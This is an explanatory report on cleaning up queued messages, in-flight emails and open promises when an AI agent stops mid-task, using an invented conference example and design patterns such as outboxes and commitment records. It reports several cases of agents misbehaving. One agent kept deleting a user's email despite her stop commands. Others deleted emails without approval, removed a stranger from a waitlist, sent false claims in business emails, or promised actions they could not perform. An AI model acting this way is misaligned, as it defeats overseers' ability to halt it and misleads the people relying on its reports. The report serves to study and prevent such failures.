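# Pending messages and commitments when an AI agent abandons a task

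## What is still pending when an agent stops

An AI agent is a software system built on a language model that takes actions through tools such as email, calendars and payment services. An agent that works for someone over hours or days writes to people, books things and makes promises, and it can stop before all of this is settled. In this report, a stop is any end to the agent's work before the task is complete. Stopping the program does not cancel a message that a mail service already holds, or notify a hotel waiting for a message that none is coming. Working out what is unfinished and who should deal with it draws on database engineering, contract law, the philosophy of promising and research into language models.

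In an invented case used throughout, an agent organising a conference for a professional association stops at 14:00 on a Tuesday. Of its 40 invitation emails, 12 have reached their recipients, three are with the mail service and their outcome is not yet known, and 25 are waiting in the outbox, a durable store from which a separate process releases outgoing messages. A post naming the speakers is scheduled for 17:00. The agent has sent a caterer a message offering €6,200 and stating that the offer is open until noon on Friday. It has also promised to confirm room numbers with a hotel by 16:00, and the hotel will release the rooms if it has no confirmation by then. The agent has written the confirmation, but it is still in the queue.

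### Four kinds of pending business

The 25 invitations in the outbox are queued messages because the agent has written them but its own system can still withhold them. The 17:00 post is also a queued message, assuming its timer runs in the association's own scheduler and not on the social network. The process that empties the outbox can run without the agent, so halting the agent at 14:00 does not by itself stop the invitations from going out.

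The three emails with the mail service are in-flight messages, meaning that an outside service has them and no one knows whether they were delivered. Treating them as sent may leave three people without an invitation, but sending them again may invite those people twice.

The agent's offer to the caterer is still open and needs no further message from the agent. If the caterer accepts at any time in the 70 hours up to Friday noon, the association may have a contract. The agent also promised the hotel that it would do a particular thing by a particular time, and the hotel is holding rooms because of that promise.

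| Item | Kind | What follows if nobody steps in |
|---|---|---|
| 25 invitations | Queued messages | The outbox releases them, for a conference with no organiser at work |
| 3 invitations | In-flight messages | Each arrives or fails, and the association does not know which |
| Speaker post | Queued message | It goes public at 17:00 |
| Catering offer | Open offer | The caterer can accept until Friday noon |
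| Hotel confirmation | Queued message that would keep a promise | It goes out if the outbox keeps running |

Freezing the whole outbox at 14:00 holds back the invitations, which is probably what the association wants, but it also holds back the hotel confirmation, so the association loses its rooms two hours later. Letting the outbox run saves the rooms but sends 25 people an invitation that someone may have to take back.

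The agent was able to keep the hotel promise when it made it, and because the confirmation already exists, the association can keep it now without restarting the agent. Some agents' promises have defects that this one lacks. *Empty Commitments* (2026) describes agents that agree to remind a user at 9 am when they have no scheduler and will not be running then, so they could never have kept the promise. It also describes agents that make a promise and have the right tool to keep it, but never call the tool.

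The association is the agent's principal, the person or organisation it acts for. The invitees, the caterer and the hotel are counterparties, which are people, organisations or other agents that the agent has dealt with but that don't own the task. Reliance is a change in someone's plans or spending because they expected the agent to do what it said. If the hotel turned away a wedding party on Monday because it expected the association to take the rooms, it has relied on the agent and lost that booking, even if nobody at the association knows.

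An agent can also harm people who never dealt with it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of ways people's dealings with agents fail, describes an agent that removed another member from a waitlist while testing what a booking interface would let it do. When asked to undo this, the agent reported that it could not restore the member's place. Anyone working from a list of the agent's counterparties would have missed that member.

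### Ways of stopping

What the agent itself can do about any of this depends on how it stopped.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how delegation to agents goes wrong, uses the term "premature termination" for an agent that stops, abandons or defers a task before completing it, for instance by handing the unfinished work back to the user. Such an agent is still running and still has its tools, so at 14:00 it could pause the outbox, write to the caterer and list what is still open.

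An agent that abandons a task may not be the right one to clean up after it. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, discusses a coding agent that failed to create a folder but carried on as if it had succeeded. It moved a user's files one by one into the nonexistent folder, which destroyed them. When the user asked it to reverse the operation, it looked for the files in that same folder. Vanlightly concludes that the failure that caused the damage also undermines the repair, and that recovery may need systems outside the agent. That seems right for an agent that stops because it has lost track of the facts, but it is less convincing for one that stops because, say, the venue has cancelled, and that is right about everything else.

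An order to halt may tell the agent to wind up, which can leave time for a few last steps, or it may kill the process and leave none. The order may also fail. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes how a director of alignment at Meta watched an agent running on OpenClaw, a personal-assistant program, begin mass-deleting her Gmail inbox. She repeatedly sent stop commands from her phone, but the agent kept going until she got to her computer and ended the process. By then it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. Because an agent can keep acting after it is ordered to stop, a list of pending business drawn up when the order is given may be wrong by the time the agent stops.

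An agent can lose its authority while it is still able to act. Suppose the association revokes the agent's permission at 14:00 but leaves the program running. The agent has the hotel confirmation ready and could still send it, but no longer has the right to. The most useful thing it can do, if the association allows even that, is pass on what it knows to somebody who does have the right. The caterer doesn't know about the change, and the law may still let the caterer treat the agent as authorised (lawyers call this apparent authority). Withdrawal can also be partial, so an agent may lose its payment credentials but keep its email account.

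An agent that uses up its budget of money or computing time can go silent as abruptly as one that crashes. But the operator can see the limit coming and reserve enough of the budget for cleanup.

A crashed agent can't act, so what happens next depends on what it had stored elsewhere and on whether a person or another program reads it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, identifies duplicate side effects as a typical failure after a restart, when the system replays actions instead of compensating for them. If a conference agent restarted and began its list of 40 from the top, it would invite twelve people a second time.

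### The comparison with driverless cars

Engineers of automated vehicles have faced a similar problem. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), a standard vocabulary for driving automation, defines a "minimal risk condition" as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. In one of its examples, a driverless car with a failed system turns on its hazard flashers, parks on the shoulder and summons help. If the failure incapacitates the driving system itself, a separate function of the vehicle brings it to a controlled stop. A crashed agent likewise needs a working mechanism outside itself. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) criticized the definition because if the minimal risk condition is whatever state a damaged system manages to reach, then every system reaches it. The center proposes distinguishing the state a system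 can attain from the state one should expect of it, given the vehicle and the road. A car that loses its sensors in a collision with a deer and stops in a live traffic lane may have reached the safest state it could, but it has still failed, because a working system would have reached the shoulder. SAE International's *AVSC Information Report on Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicle (ADS-DV) Stopped Conditions* (2025) has since expanded the vocabulary with a taxonomy of stopped conditions.

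The gap between what is attainable and what is expected applies to agents too. A crashed agent can attain nothing, but that is no reason to expect less for the hotel. The idea of a stable stopped state fits agents badly. Most of the danger in a moving car ends when it stops, and the passengers can see that the trip is over, but most of what an agent has set going is in other people's systems and diaries. Although the conference agent has stopped by 14:00, the post still goes out at 17:00, and the caterer, who can't see that the agent has stopped, may be planning a menu. An agent would be in a stable state only once somebody had settled or taken over each item of its pending business, which is far from true of the conference.

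### Earlier guidance on stopping halfway

OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023) describes a case similar to the conference case. An agent is scheduling a five-person meeting, and someone turns it off when it has sent only two of the invitations. OpenAI treats the ability to turn an agent off as crude but critical, and suggests that deployers might have to let users shut an agent down gracefully at any time, either entirely or for one category of action. For the half-scheduled meeting, the agent would set up a fallback in advance, such as an already running script that would tell the two invitees that the agent has terminated and the meeting may not occur. Such fallbacks are also useful when an agent crashes.

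This is a good idea, but the script would be hard to keep current. One written at 13:00 on Tuesday would have the wrong list of invitees by 14:00 unless the agent revised it after every email. It would also need a rule for the three messages in flight, and notifying people would not deal with the post or the rooms. OpenAI acknowledges that fallbacks become harder to maintain as an agent's sequences of actions grow more complex, and that a graceful fallback might itself need "significant agentic behavior", perhaps from a second agent. It leaves open the question of where that approach would fail. It also concedes that shutting down can sometimes do more harm than good, for example when a malfunctioning agent is helping in a life-threatening emergency.

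*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examines the systems around agents. Two of its proposals are relevant when an agent stops. Rollbacks are mechanisms to void or undo what an agent has done, as when a bank voids a fraudulent payment or a social network takes down a post. Commitment devices enforce commitments. One example is escrow, in which a third party holds money until the agreed condition is met.

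Rollbacks and commitment devices both have limits. Some actions are practically impossible to undo, and for those Chan and colleagues suggest prevention or another remedy such as compensation. Businesses may resist having to undo actions, since merchants have trouble predicting demand when orders can be reversed. Easy rollbacks could also weaken the incentive to watch the agent. A commitment device that alters the agent's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it performs the promised action is easy to defeat because the user can shut the agent down. The conference agent's promise to the hotel would have been about as fragile if the agent had only intended to write at 15:55, whereas money held in escrow for the caterer would still be there after the agent stopped.

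The two proposals are also in tension, because rollbacks make an agent's actions easier to undo, while commitment devices make them harder to undo. Anyone cleaning up after a stop needs to know which of the agent's actions were meant to be final. Rollback mechanisms were still rare in the research literature in mid-2026. *Always-On Agents* found that only 27 of the 435 works it coded exposed one.

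*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, January 2026), Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should behave, compares an agent's decision to quit a task to a surgeon's. A surgeon with doubts about an operation should decline to perform it rather than stop partway through, and Claude should likewise raise its concerns before starting a task, because incomplete actions "can sometimes cause more harm than either completing or not starting them". The document also says Claude should comply when Anthropic itself tells it to pause or stop, partly because this "null action" is rarely harmful.

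These passages partly conflict in the conference example. Doing nothing from 14:00 onwards loses the rooms if the outbox stops, and sends the invitations if it keeps running. But the passages concern different decisions. An agent choosing whether to quit can weigh what it would leave behind. A person ordering a halt may do so because they no longer trust how the agent weighs such things, and Askell and Carlsmith also defend the halt as an important safety mechanism in its own right. If unfinished business were grounds for putting off a halt, an agent would always have grounds. It seems better to accept the halt at once and arrange the clean-up so that it does not depend on the agent's consent or survival.

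### A business declared closed

An early experiment shows that an agent achieves little by announcing that it has stopped. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave language models a simulated vending-machine business to run, with $500 to start and a fee of $2 a day. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average result of the models tested. In the shortest of its five runs, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the model treated its orders as delivered before the goods had arrived, and its attempts to restock the machine failed. It also wrongly believed that ten days without sales would end the run, when a run ended early only after ten consecutive days of unpaid fees.

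The model searched for a support team that did not exist, emailed a final notice of closure "To All Concerned Parties", and then treated the business as shut. The simulation kept charging $2 a day. The model reported the charges as unauthorised and then, in an email to the FBI, as a cybercrime. When automatically prompted to continue, it replied that the business was dead. It answered a later prompt with a mock entry from a crime database, listing $24 as stolen and $476 as under attack.

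Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, so the run is weak evidence about what current models do. Tests of this sort have moved on too, and *AutoVend* (2026) lists a Vending-Bench 2 that lasts a simulated year and several benchmarks built around shops and warehouses. But the problem does not depend on the model being weak. A closure notice is only a message, so even a lucid agent that sent one and stopped would have kept owing the fee until someone with the power to end it did so. The collapse began with a mistake about whether an order had arrived, and Backlund and Petersson add that a person could have recovered easily by waiting for the delivery email or checking the inventory again later.

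## Recording what has been queued, sent and promised

Whoever clears up after the conference agent also has to check facts, such as which 12 people already have an invitation and what the hotel expects by 16:00. A crashed agent can't supply these facts, so the association needs a record that somebody can read without the agent. The agent's software has to write that record as the work goes along.

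### Why the agent's memory is not enough

An agent that is still running may also have lost these facts. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long task outgrows the window, the agent's software replaces the history with a shorter version, usually a summary. This is called compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that the model no longer receives the discarded text for the rest of the session. If the summary of Tuesday morning's work omits the promise to the hotel, an agent asked at 14:00 what it has promised will leave the hotel out.

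In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to review an inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction. In a larger test, the compaction methods kept 17% of such instructions on average, while a separate program that stored them outside the summary kept over 90%. The study tested a user's instructions rather than promises to outsiders. Promises may survive better because the summaries are meant to preserve next steps, and a promise is often a next step, but one due in three weeks is easy to leave out.

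Models also drop promises in quite short conversations. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) had an assistant in a team chat promise to do something once a condition was met, such as booking a room once the agenda was final. When nobody cancelled and the operator had set no policy on cancelling, four of the six models failed to keep the promise in 17% to 64% of runs. Some of these failures came from one kind of request that didn't include the text to be posted, so some models asked for the text instead of posting.

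A to-do list helps somewhat. In Liu and Gabriel's *PM-Bench* (2026), agents carried out delayed tasks over a simulated week. The best setup scored 65.1% on a measure that penalises both missed tasks and actions taken when not due. Agents that kept a running list came second, at 62.8%, and had the fewest false alarms of the competitive setups. However, the list was kept in the model's own context, so a crash would have destroyed it. The strongest model tested was GPT-5.4, and newer models may do better.

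### Storing messages before sending them

If the agent's software sends a confirmation to the hotel and crashes before updating its task list, the list still shows the confirmation as outstanding, and a restarted agent sends it again. If the software updates the list first, a crash can leave the confirmation marked as sent when it wasn't, which is worse because nobody reading the list would know to act.

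The software architect Chris Richardson describes a standard remedy in *Pattern: Transactional outbox*. It relies on the database transaction, a group of changes that a database makes either all together or not at all. For the hotel confirmation it would work like this:

1. The agent's software opens a transaction. Within it, the software marks the confirmation as written in the task's state and adds the message to the outbox, a table in the same database.
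2. The database commits the transaction, making both changes permanent. If the software crashes before this point, the database discards both.
3. A separate process, the relay, finds the message in the outbox and hands it to the mail service.
4. The relay marks the message as sent.

If the agent crashes before the commit, no confirmation is recorded, so a restarted agent can see that it still has to write one. If it crashes after the commit, the message is already in the outbox and the relay can send it without the agent. In both cases, the task's state correctly shows whether the message exists in the outbox.

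The relay can check the outbox table at intervals. This works with any SQL database but makes it tricky to keep messages in order, as Richardson notes in *Pattern: Polling publisher*. Order would matter if the agent had queued an invitation followed by a correction. The relay can instead read the database's log of changes, but duplicates are then hard to avoid, according to *Pattern: Transaction log tailing*.

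The two systems do not change at the same instant. morling.dev's *Revisiting the Outbox Pattern* gives the example of a service that stores an appointment and sends a notification about it. The pattern guarantees only that the notification will follow eventually, so the appointment can exist before anyone outside the service knows about it. This gap is usually short, but if somebody pauses the relay after an agent stops, it lasts until a person decides what to do with the queue.

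If the relay itself crashes after handing over a message but before marking it as sent, it will send the message again on restart. In Richardson's solution, the receiving program records message identifiers and ignores any it has already processed. That works between programs, but an invitee would still get two emails. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a more cautious outbox for language-model agents. After a crash, Cordon resends a dispatched message only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed, and otherwise sets the message aside for someone to investigate. Richardson's relay might resend the conference's three in-flight invitations, while Cordon would hold them until someone had checked. A duplicate invitation is a small embarrassment, but the risk of paying a caterer twice would be a good reason to prefer Cordon's rule.

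Each entry in Cordon's outbox holds the destination, the content, links to the earlier results the agent derived it from, the authority for sending it, a key that prevents duplicates, and a status. The links serve as the reason for the message and point to the actual emails and files rather than the model's account of its reasoning, so a person could check that the room numbers came from the hotel's list. An approval covers one action, one destination and one period of time.

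The expiry time should have its own field, because an approval may still be valid on Wednesday when the message is no longer useful. The hotel confirmation, for example, will be useless after 16:00.

All this depends on every message going through the outbox. Richardson says the pattern's main drawback is that a developer might forget to write the message there, and an agent that can fill in a web form can easily send one without using the outbox. Cordon therefore intercepts the agent's tool calls, and either rejects those whose effects it can't determine or records them as violations.

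### Recording commitments

The outbox won't show the catering offer as unfinished, because that message has already been sent. It also wouldn't show the promise to the hotel if the agent had not yet written the confirmation. Commitments need their own record, and computer scientists worked out most of its form long before language-model agents existed.

In *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh (1999) writes a commitment as C(x, y, G, p). The debtor x owes it to the creditor y that the condition p will come true, and G is the group whose norms apply if they disagree. Singh judges p by the state of the world, not by what any agent believes. By that standard, the hotel promise is kept when the hotel has the room numbers, whether or not the agent believes it sent them.

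Later versions split p into a condition and an action, so that the debtor owes the action if the condition holds. *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents* (2026) adds an identifier, a due date, the authority for the commitment, the evidence needed to prove it was fulfilled, and the remedy if it wasn't. To clean up after an agent stops, the association needs at least the debtor, creditor, condition, action, deadline and status.

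Wei and colleagues treat the assistant as the debtor for a promise it makes. That is natural in a chat, but once the assistant stops, nobody is left to keep the promise. The conference record should therefore name the association as debtor and note that the agent made the promise. This does not settle whether the law binds the association to keep it.

*A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* (Meneguzzi, Telang and Singh, 2013) sets out a life cycle for these records. A commitment becomes active when someone creates it. It is conditional until its condition is met, and then "detached", meaning the debtor owes the action outright. The catering offer is conditional on the caterer's acceptance. The hotel promise has no condition, so the association has owed the confirmation since the agent promised it. The table combines this life cycle with Singh's earlier list of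 who may do what.

| Event | Who can bring it about | Status afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The promised thing happens | Normally the debtor | Fulfilled |
| The condition fails to come true in time | Nobody; time runs out | Expired |
| Release | The creditor or the group | Released |
| Cancellation while still conditional | The debtor, within the group's rules | Terminated |
| Cancellation once the action is owed | The debtor | Violated |
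| The deadline for an owed action passes | Nobody; time runs out | Violated |
| Transfer to a new debtor | The new debtor or the group | Active |
| Transfer to a new creditor | The old creditor, if authorised, or the group | Active |

The agent stopping is not one of these events, so the hotel promise has the same status at 14:01 as at 13:59, and the association still owes the confirmation. Transferring the promise to a member of staff does not fully free the association either, because the original debtor remains ultimately responsible, according to Singh's course *Service-Oriented Computing* (2019). Meneguzzi and colleagues also allow a debtor to suspend a commitment and reactivate it later, but marking the promise as suspended in the association's database won't persuade the hotel to hold the rooms past 16:00.

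If the agent has to update each status itself, every status freezes when it stops. Chopra and Singh (2015), in *Cupid*, avoid this by storing only dated events and having the database work out the status whenever someone asks. In their notation, for a commitment with creating event c, condition r and action u:

- expired = c except r
- violated = (c and r) except u

Here "except" means that the event did not happen within its allowed time. In one of their examples, a merchant quotes a price and promises to ship within five days of payment if the customer pays at least 90% of the price within ten days of the quote. If no payment arrives in those ten days, the commitment expires. If the payment arrives but the goods don't ship within the next five days, the merchant has violated the commitment. For the hotel promise, a query at 15:59 would return "active". At 16:01, with no confirmation on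 file, it would return "violated", even if nobody had updated the database since 14:00.

Someone still has to decide which event shows that the debtor has kept the commitment. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) counts a commitment as discharged only when the party that delegated the work has verified the evidence, and it does not treat weak evidence as proof of a breach. In the hotel example, a reply acknowledging the room numbers would be good evidence. The relay's "sent" mark would be weaker because the email might have bounced.

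### Promises that were empty from the start

The record can also contain promises that the agent had no way of keeping, like the 9 am reminders in *Empty Commitments*. The study defines an empty commitment as a promise to act after the current turn that nothing in the agent's tools or software can carry out. A turn is everything the agent does between receiving a user's message and handing control back. The promise can be empty in three ways:

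- In a capability failure, the agent has no tool for the job, as when it promises to email a summary and has no email.
- In a temporal failure, the action falls due when the agent won't be running, and it has no means of scheduling it.
- In an agentive failure, the agent promises that someone else will act ("a colleague will call you back") but can't pass on the request.

Even when the right tool exists, the agent has to anchor the promise, which means calling that tool in the same turn. The study counts a response as a failure if it contains an empty promise, an unanchored promise or a false claim that the job is already done.

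The researchers gave 293 requests to four open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Users asked, for example, to be reminded to pay the rent or told when a software build finished. The models worked in five setups. One had no tools, and another had only basics such as a clock and a calculator. The other three had those basics plus either a scheduler, a memory, or a ticket system for reaching human staff.

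With no tools and no description of their limits, the models failed in 45.9% of responses, ranging from 35.5% for Qwen3.5 9B to 59.7% for Ministral 3 14B. The rate was 32.8% with the basic tools, 14.8% with the scheduler, 28.8% with memory and 23.7% with tickets. GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, failed in only 4.4% of responses without tools. Its rate was low mostly because it declined or told users how to do the job themselves. It also judged the responses, including its own.

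The 45.9% figure probably overstates how often this happens in ordinary use. The researchers wrote just over half of the requests from templates, and the failure rate was 26.2% on requests taken from voice-assistant commands. Giving the models a customer-service role lowered the overall rate to 30.6%, but more than a quarter of their promises were then that a colleague or team would act, compared with about 1% for a general assistant. An agent that writes for a professional association is closer to the customer-service case.

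The study tested three fixes. The first gave the model information about when it runs and what it can remember. The second gave it firm instructions to call the right tool or admit that it couldn't help. The third ran a checker on each finished reply and had the model rewrite any that the checker flagged. The table gives the change in percentage points. A wrongful refusal means the model declined something it could have done.

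| Fix | Failures, no tools | Failures, with scheduler | Wrongful refusals, with scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Give firm instructions | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Rewriting the reply looks like the best fix, although it raised wrongful refusals by 5.0 points in the memory setup. But it works by removing the promise, so the user learns that no reminder is coming but still doesn't get one. None of the fixes reliably got the models to call the scheduler when they promised something. With a scheduler available, the open-weight models left 7.6% of the promises that needed it unanchored, and GPT-6.1 Sol left 1.2%, excluding replies that mainly asked the user for details.

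To test the checker, two people labelled 300 of the responses, including 100 that they both labelled. The checker detected 92% of the failures they found, but they judged only 69% of the responses it flagged to be failures. It tended to misclassify refusals and clarifying questions as promises. Across all outcome categories, it matched the human labels 77% of the time, with a kappa of 0.70 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). The kappa between the two people was 0.94. Even if every disputed case was a false alarm, the open-weight models would still have failed in at least 31.5% of responses without tools.

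So some of a stopped agent's promises had nothing in place to fulfil them even before it stopped, and restarting it won't help with those. The person waiting can't tell the difference, though, and somebody else may still be able to do what the agent promised. If the agent had told the hotel that a colleague would phone at 15:00 but had not told any colleague, the association could still make the call if someone found the promise in time. The commitment record should therefore have another field for how the promise will be kept, such as a scheduled job or a message in the outbox. If that field is empty, the promise needs a person's attention whether or not the agent has stopped.

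### Finding promises nobody recorded

An agent can make a promise in the middle of an email and never enter it in the record. The email stays in the mail provider's sent folder, so the association can search for the promise there.

Software has been able to find promises in text for some time. *Smart To-Do* (2020) used a classifier to find sentences in which the sender of an email promised to do something. Of the sentences it flagged, 86% were promises, and it found 84% of all the promises. The newer detector in *Empty Commitments* was correct for 94% of the responses it flagged, but it found only 69% of those in which people saw a promise. The two tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but both tools missed promises. After an agent stops, a missed promise does more harm than a false alarm, which a person can dismiss in seconds, so it makes sense to set such a tool to flag too much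 rather than too little.

The *Empty Commitments* detector deliberately ignores text written on a user's behalf, such as a draft email. That would have to change before anyone used it on the conference agent's mail, because this agent makes its promises in emails, and a promise in an email an agent has sent is usually real. The exclusion made sense for chat. When the researchers ran the detector on chat logs from 2023 and 2024, people checked 49 of the flagged promises and found that only 7 were real. Most of the others were in stories, emails and role-play that users had asked for, or described work within the same reply.

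Once a tool has found the promises, they need to be compared with the record. The method in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) would transfer well. The study examined 2,583 emails between agents running rival vending businesses in a simulation. A language model picked out the factual claims in each email, and ordinary code checked them against the simulator's log. The association could have a model pick out promises and have code look for a matching entry, so a person would need to read only the promises with no match.

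Their results are also a reason not to use sent mail as evidence of what an agent has done. They classed 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, and most of these contained claims that the log showed to be false. If an agent emails a supplier to say it has paid a deposit, the email is evidence that the supplier may expect the money, but only the bank's records can confirm whether the agent paid.

### The conference records at 14:00

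The outbox holds one entry for each message. This table shows the entries for the first invitation still waiting, the speaker post and the hotel confirmation. The approvals and expiry times are illustrative.

| Field | Invitation | Speaker post | Hotel confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Invitee 16 | The association's public feed | Hotel reservations desk |
| Content | Invitation text | Speakers' names | Room numbers |
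| Reason | Guest list | Publicity plan | Commitment H1 |
| Approval | Organising committee, for this list and text | Organising committee, for Tuesday 17:00 | Standing permission to confirm rooms |
| Expiry | Last day for replies | None set | Tuesday 16:00 |
| Key | invite-16 | post-1 | hotel-1 |
| Status | Waiting | Waiting until 17:00 | Waiting |

The record lists invitations 13 to 15 as "handed over, outcome unknown", with any reference number the mail service returned, so that someone can ask what happened to them.

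| Field | H1: hotel | C1: caterer |
|---|---|---|
| Debtor | The association | The association |
| Creditor | The hotel | The caterer |
| Condition | None | The caterer accepts by Friday noon |
| Action | Confirm room numbers | Pay €6,200 for the catering |
| Deadline | Tuesday 16:00 | Not stated in the offer |
| Means | Outbox entry hotel-1 | None yet |
| Status | Active, owed now | Active, conditional |

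The record should also list what others have promised the association. The hotel has agreed to hold the rooms until 16:00, and a staff member who knows that can call and ask for another hour.

The cross-reference between H1 and hotel-1 helps someone decide whether to freeze the whole outbox or let it run. Before freezing it, they can search the database for waiting messages that would keep a promise, and they will find only the hotel confirmation. The speaker post's expiry is blank, so if someone freezes the outbox on Tuesday and restarts it on Thursday, the post will go out then, whether or not the speakers are still coming.

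## Stopping messages before they leave

At 14:00 the association can see from its records which messages are waiting. Whether it can still stop one depends on how far the message has got and on which program receives the stop order.

### The path of one email

Invitation 16 goes through these steps on its way to the invitee:

1. The model produces a tool call, which is text naming the email tool, the recipient and the wording. Nothing has happened outside the agent yet, and the agent's software can refuse to run the call.
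2. The software writes the invitation to the outbox. Anyone with the right to edit the outbox can now mark the invitation as held.
3. The relay, a worker process that empties the outbox, picks up the invitation and calls the mail provider. To stop it here, an order has to reach the worker.
4. The provider accepts the invitation and puts it in its own queue. The association can only ask the provider to cancel it, if the provider offers that.
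5. The provider's server passes the invitation to the invitee's mail server. Once that server confirms that it has accepted the message, nobody on the sending side can withhold it, and the association can only try to recall it.

Pausing the model affects only the first step. The worker often runs on another machine and has its own password for the mail provider, so it can keep sending messages while the model is paused.

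The commit point is the last moment at which the system can withhold an effect on the outside world. For an email that the provider sends immediately, this is when the worker calls the provider. A worker may load several messages at a time. If it read all 25 invitations into memory at 13:59, marking them as held at 14:00 would change the database but not the worker's copy. A common remedy is for the worker to claim each message just before sending it, by changing its status from "waiting" to "sending" in a single database operation that works only if the status is still "waiting". A person stops a message by changing "waiting" to "held" in the same way. The database lets only one of these changes succeed, so the result shows which came first. If the worker sends one message at a time, there is never more than one unsent message that can no longer be stopped.

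### Stop orders that went to the wrong place

When an OpenClaw agent was deleting her email, the director of alignment at Meta typed stop commands into a chat on her phone, but the agent kept going. Commands in a chat are just text for the model to read. Either the software did not interrupt the agent's run to deliver them, or the model read them and continued anyway. Ending the process on her computer worked because it didn't depend on the model. An agent's stop button should therefore act directly on the agent's software and the sending worker.

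In February 2026, Bloomberg reported another OpenClaw incident. Chris Boyd, a software engineer, had given the agent access to iMessage, and it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and also wrote to random contacts. Even a perfect stop button is of limited use in such a case, because many of the messages have been sent before anyone notices.

A limit on the sending rate would help more. Slack, the workplace chat service, lets a program schedule at most 30 messages to post within a five-minute window. An outbox with the same limit would take about 80 minutes to send 500 messages, so someone who noticed the problem after ten minutes could still stop most of them.

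### Short delays and scheduled sends

Gmail's "Undo Send" holds a message briefly before sending it. According to Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages*, the user can choose a cancellation period of 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds and click Undo during that period to cancel the message. The button is meant for a person looking at a screen, but an agent's outbox can have its own, longer delay. Ten minutes would barely affect the invitations, but the same delay on a hotel confirmation written at 15:55 would lose the rooms, so the delay must depend on when the message expires.

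Some mail servers let other programs cancel a message too. JMAP, an internet standard for connecting mail programs to mail servers (RFC 8621), gives every submitted email an "undo status" of pending, final or canceled. If a program changes "pending" to "canceled" and the server accepts the change, the message has not reached any of its original recipients. The server can reject the change, because "pending" only means that canceling may be possible, and some servers leave the status at "pending" after the chance has passed. On servers that can't cancel messages, the status is "final" from the start.

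The status also becomes final once the server has irrevocably relayed the message to even one recipient. An email to 25 people can therefore become impossible to cancel when the first copy leaves, whereas 25 separate emails can each be cancelled until they leave. Under JMAP, deleting the email or the record of its submission removes evidence of the send without stopping it.

An agent can also submit a message early and have the mail server hold it. *SMTP Submission Service Extension for Future Message Release* (White and Vaudreuil, 2007; RFC 4865) extends SMTP, the protocol for sending email, so that the sender can specify a delay in seconds or a release time. The extension adds no commands, so the sender cannot cancel a held message through SMTP and needs another route, such as JMAP or the provider's own controls.

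Commercial services that do allow cancellation have different deadlines:

- Slack accepts messages up to 120 days ahead but won't delete one that is due within 60 seconds, according to Slack's *chat.deleteScheduledMessage method*. It returns the same error for a message that is too close to posting, one that it has already posted and an identifier that never existed, so the error alone does not reveal whether the message went out.
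- SendGrid, a bulk email service, stops accepting cancellations 10 minutes before the send time, according to Twilio's *Cancel scheduled sends*.
- Roam, another workplace chat service, accepts cancellations up to the send time and for a few seconds afterwards. In those last seconds it may report success and deliver the message anyway, as Roam's *Cancel a scheduled message* warns.
- Gmail turns a cancelled message back into a draft, which preserves the wording, according to Google's *Schedule emails to send*. It may also send a scheduled email a few minutes late.
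- Resend, an email service for developers, accepts messages up to 30 days ahead. It does not allow anyone to reschedule a cancelled one, as Resend's *Introducing the Schedule Email API* explains, so the sender would have to submit it again.

The 17:00 speaker post is in the association's own scheduler, so the association can stop it until it publishes. If the conference agent had scheduled it through Slack, the association would have to delete it by 16:59. For a SendGrid email due at 17:00, the deadline would be 16:50. The extra time is a good reason to keep timers in-house, although a post that has to go out will then depend on the scheduler still running.

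If the association revokes a misbehaving agent's credentials first, it may lose the ability to cancel messages the agent has scheduled. Slack requires a valid access token to delete a scheduled message, and Roam accepts a cancellation only from the identity that scheduled the message. It would be safer to cancel the scheduled messages before revoking access, or to remove the permission to send while keeping the permission to cancel.

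### Sagas and compensation

Many business systems let each step take effect immediately and repair the damage if a later step fails. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described this approach for databases in 1987 and called it a saga. Each step in a saga, T1, T2, …, Tn, has a compensating action, C1, C2, …, Cn, that offsets the step without erasing it, as a refund offsets a payment. If the saga fails after step 3, the system runs C3, C2 and C1 in that order, because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

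Suppose the conference agent books a room, orders a projector for it and emails the speaker, and then the speaker's flight booking fails. A saga would cancel the projector and then the room, perhaps for a fee. The only compensating action for the email is a second email, and the speaker may already have read the first and told colleagues.

*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) proposes that an agent's effects become visible only after the required operations and checks succeed. Otherwise, "recoverable effects" are rolled back or compensated. An email is not recoverable in this sense, so the only protection is gating, which means holding the email until the rest of the work is settled.

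### How Atomix holds back an email

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines compensation and gating in a program of about 2,000 lines that sits between an agent and its tools. For each tool, a developer writes an adapter, a short piece of code that specifies what the tool reads or changes and whether the effect can be undone. Atomix groups related tool calls into a transaction, which either commits or aborts, and handles each call according to the kind of effect it has.

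| Effect class | Example | Before the decision | On commit | On abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, sometimes at a cost | Refundable hotel booking | Runs at once | Stands | Atomix runs the compensating action |
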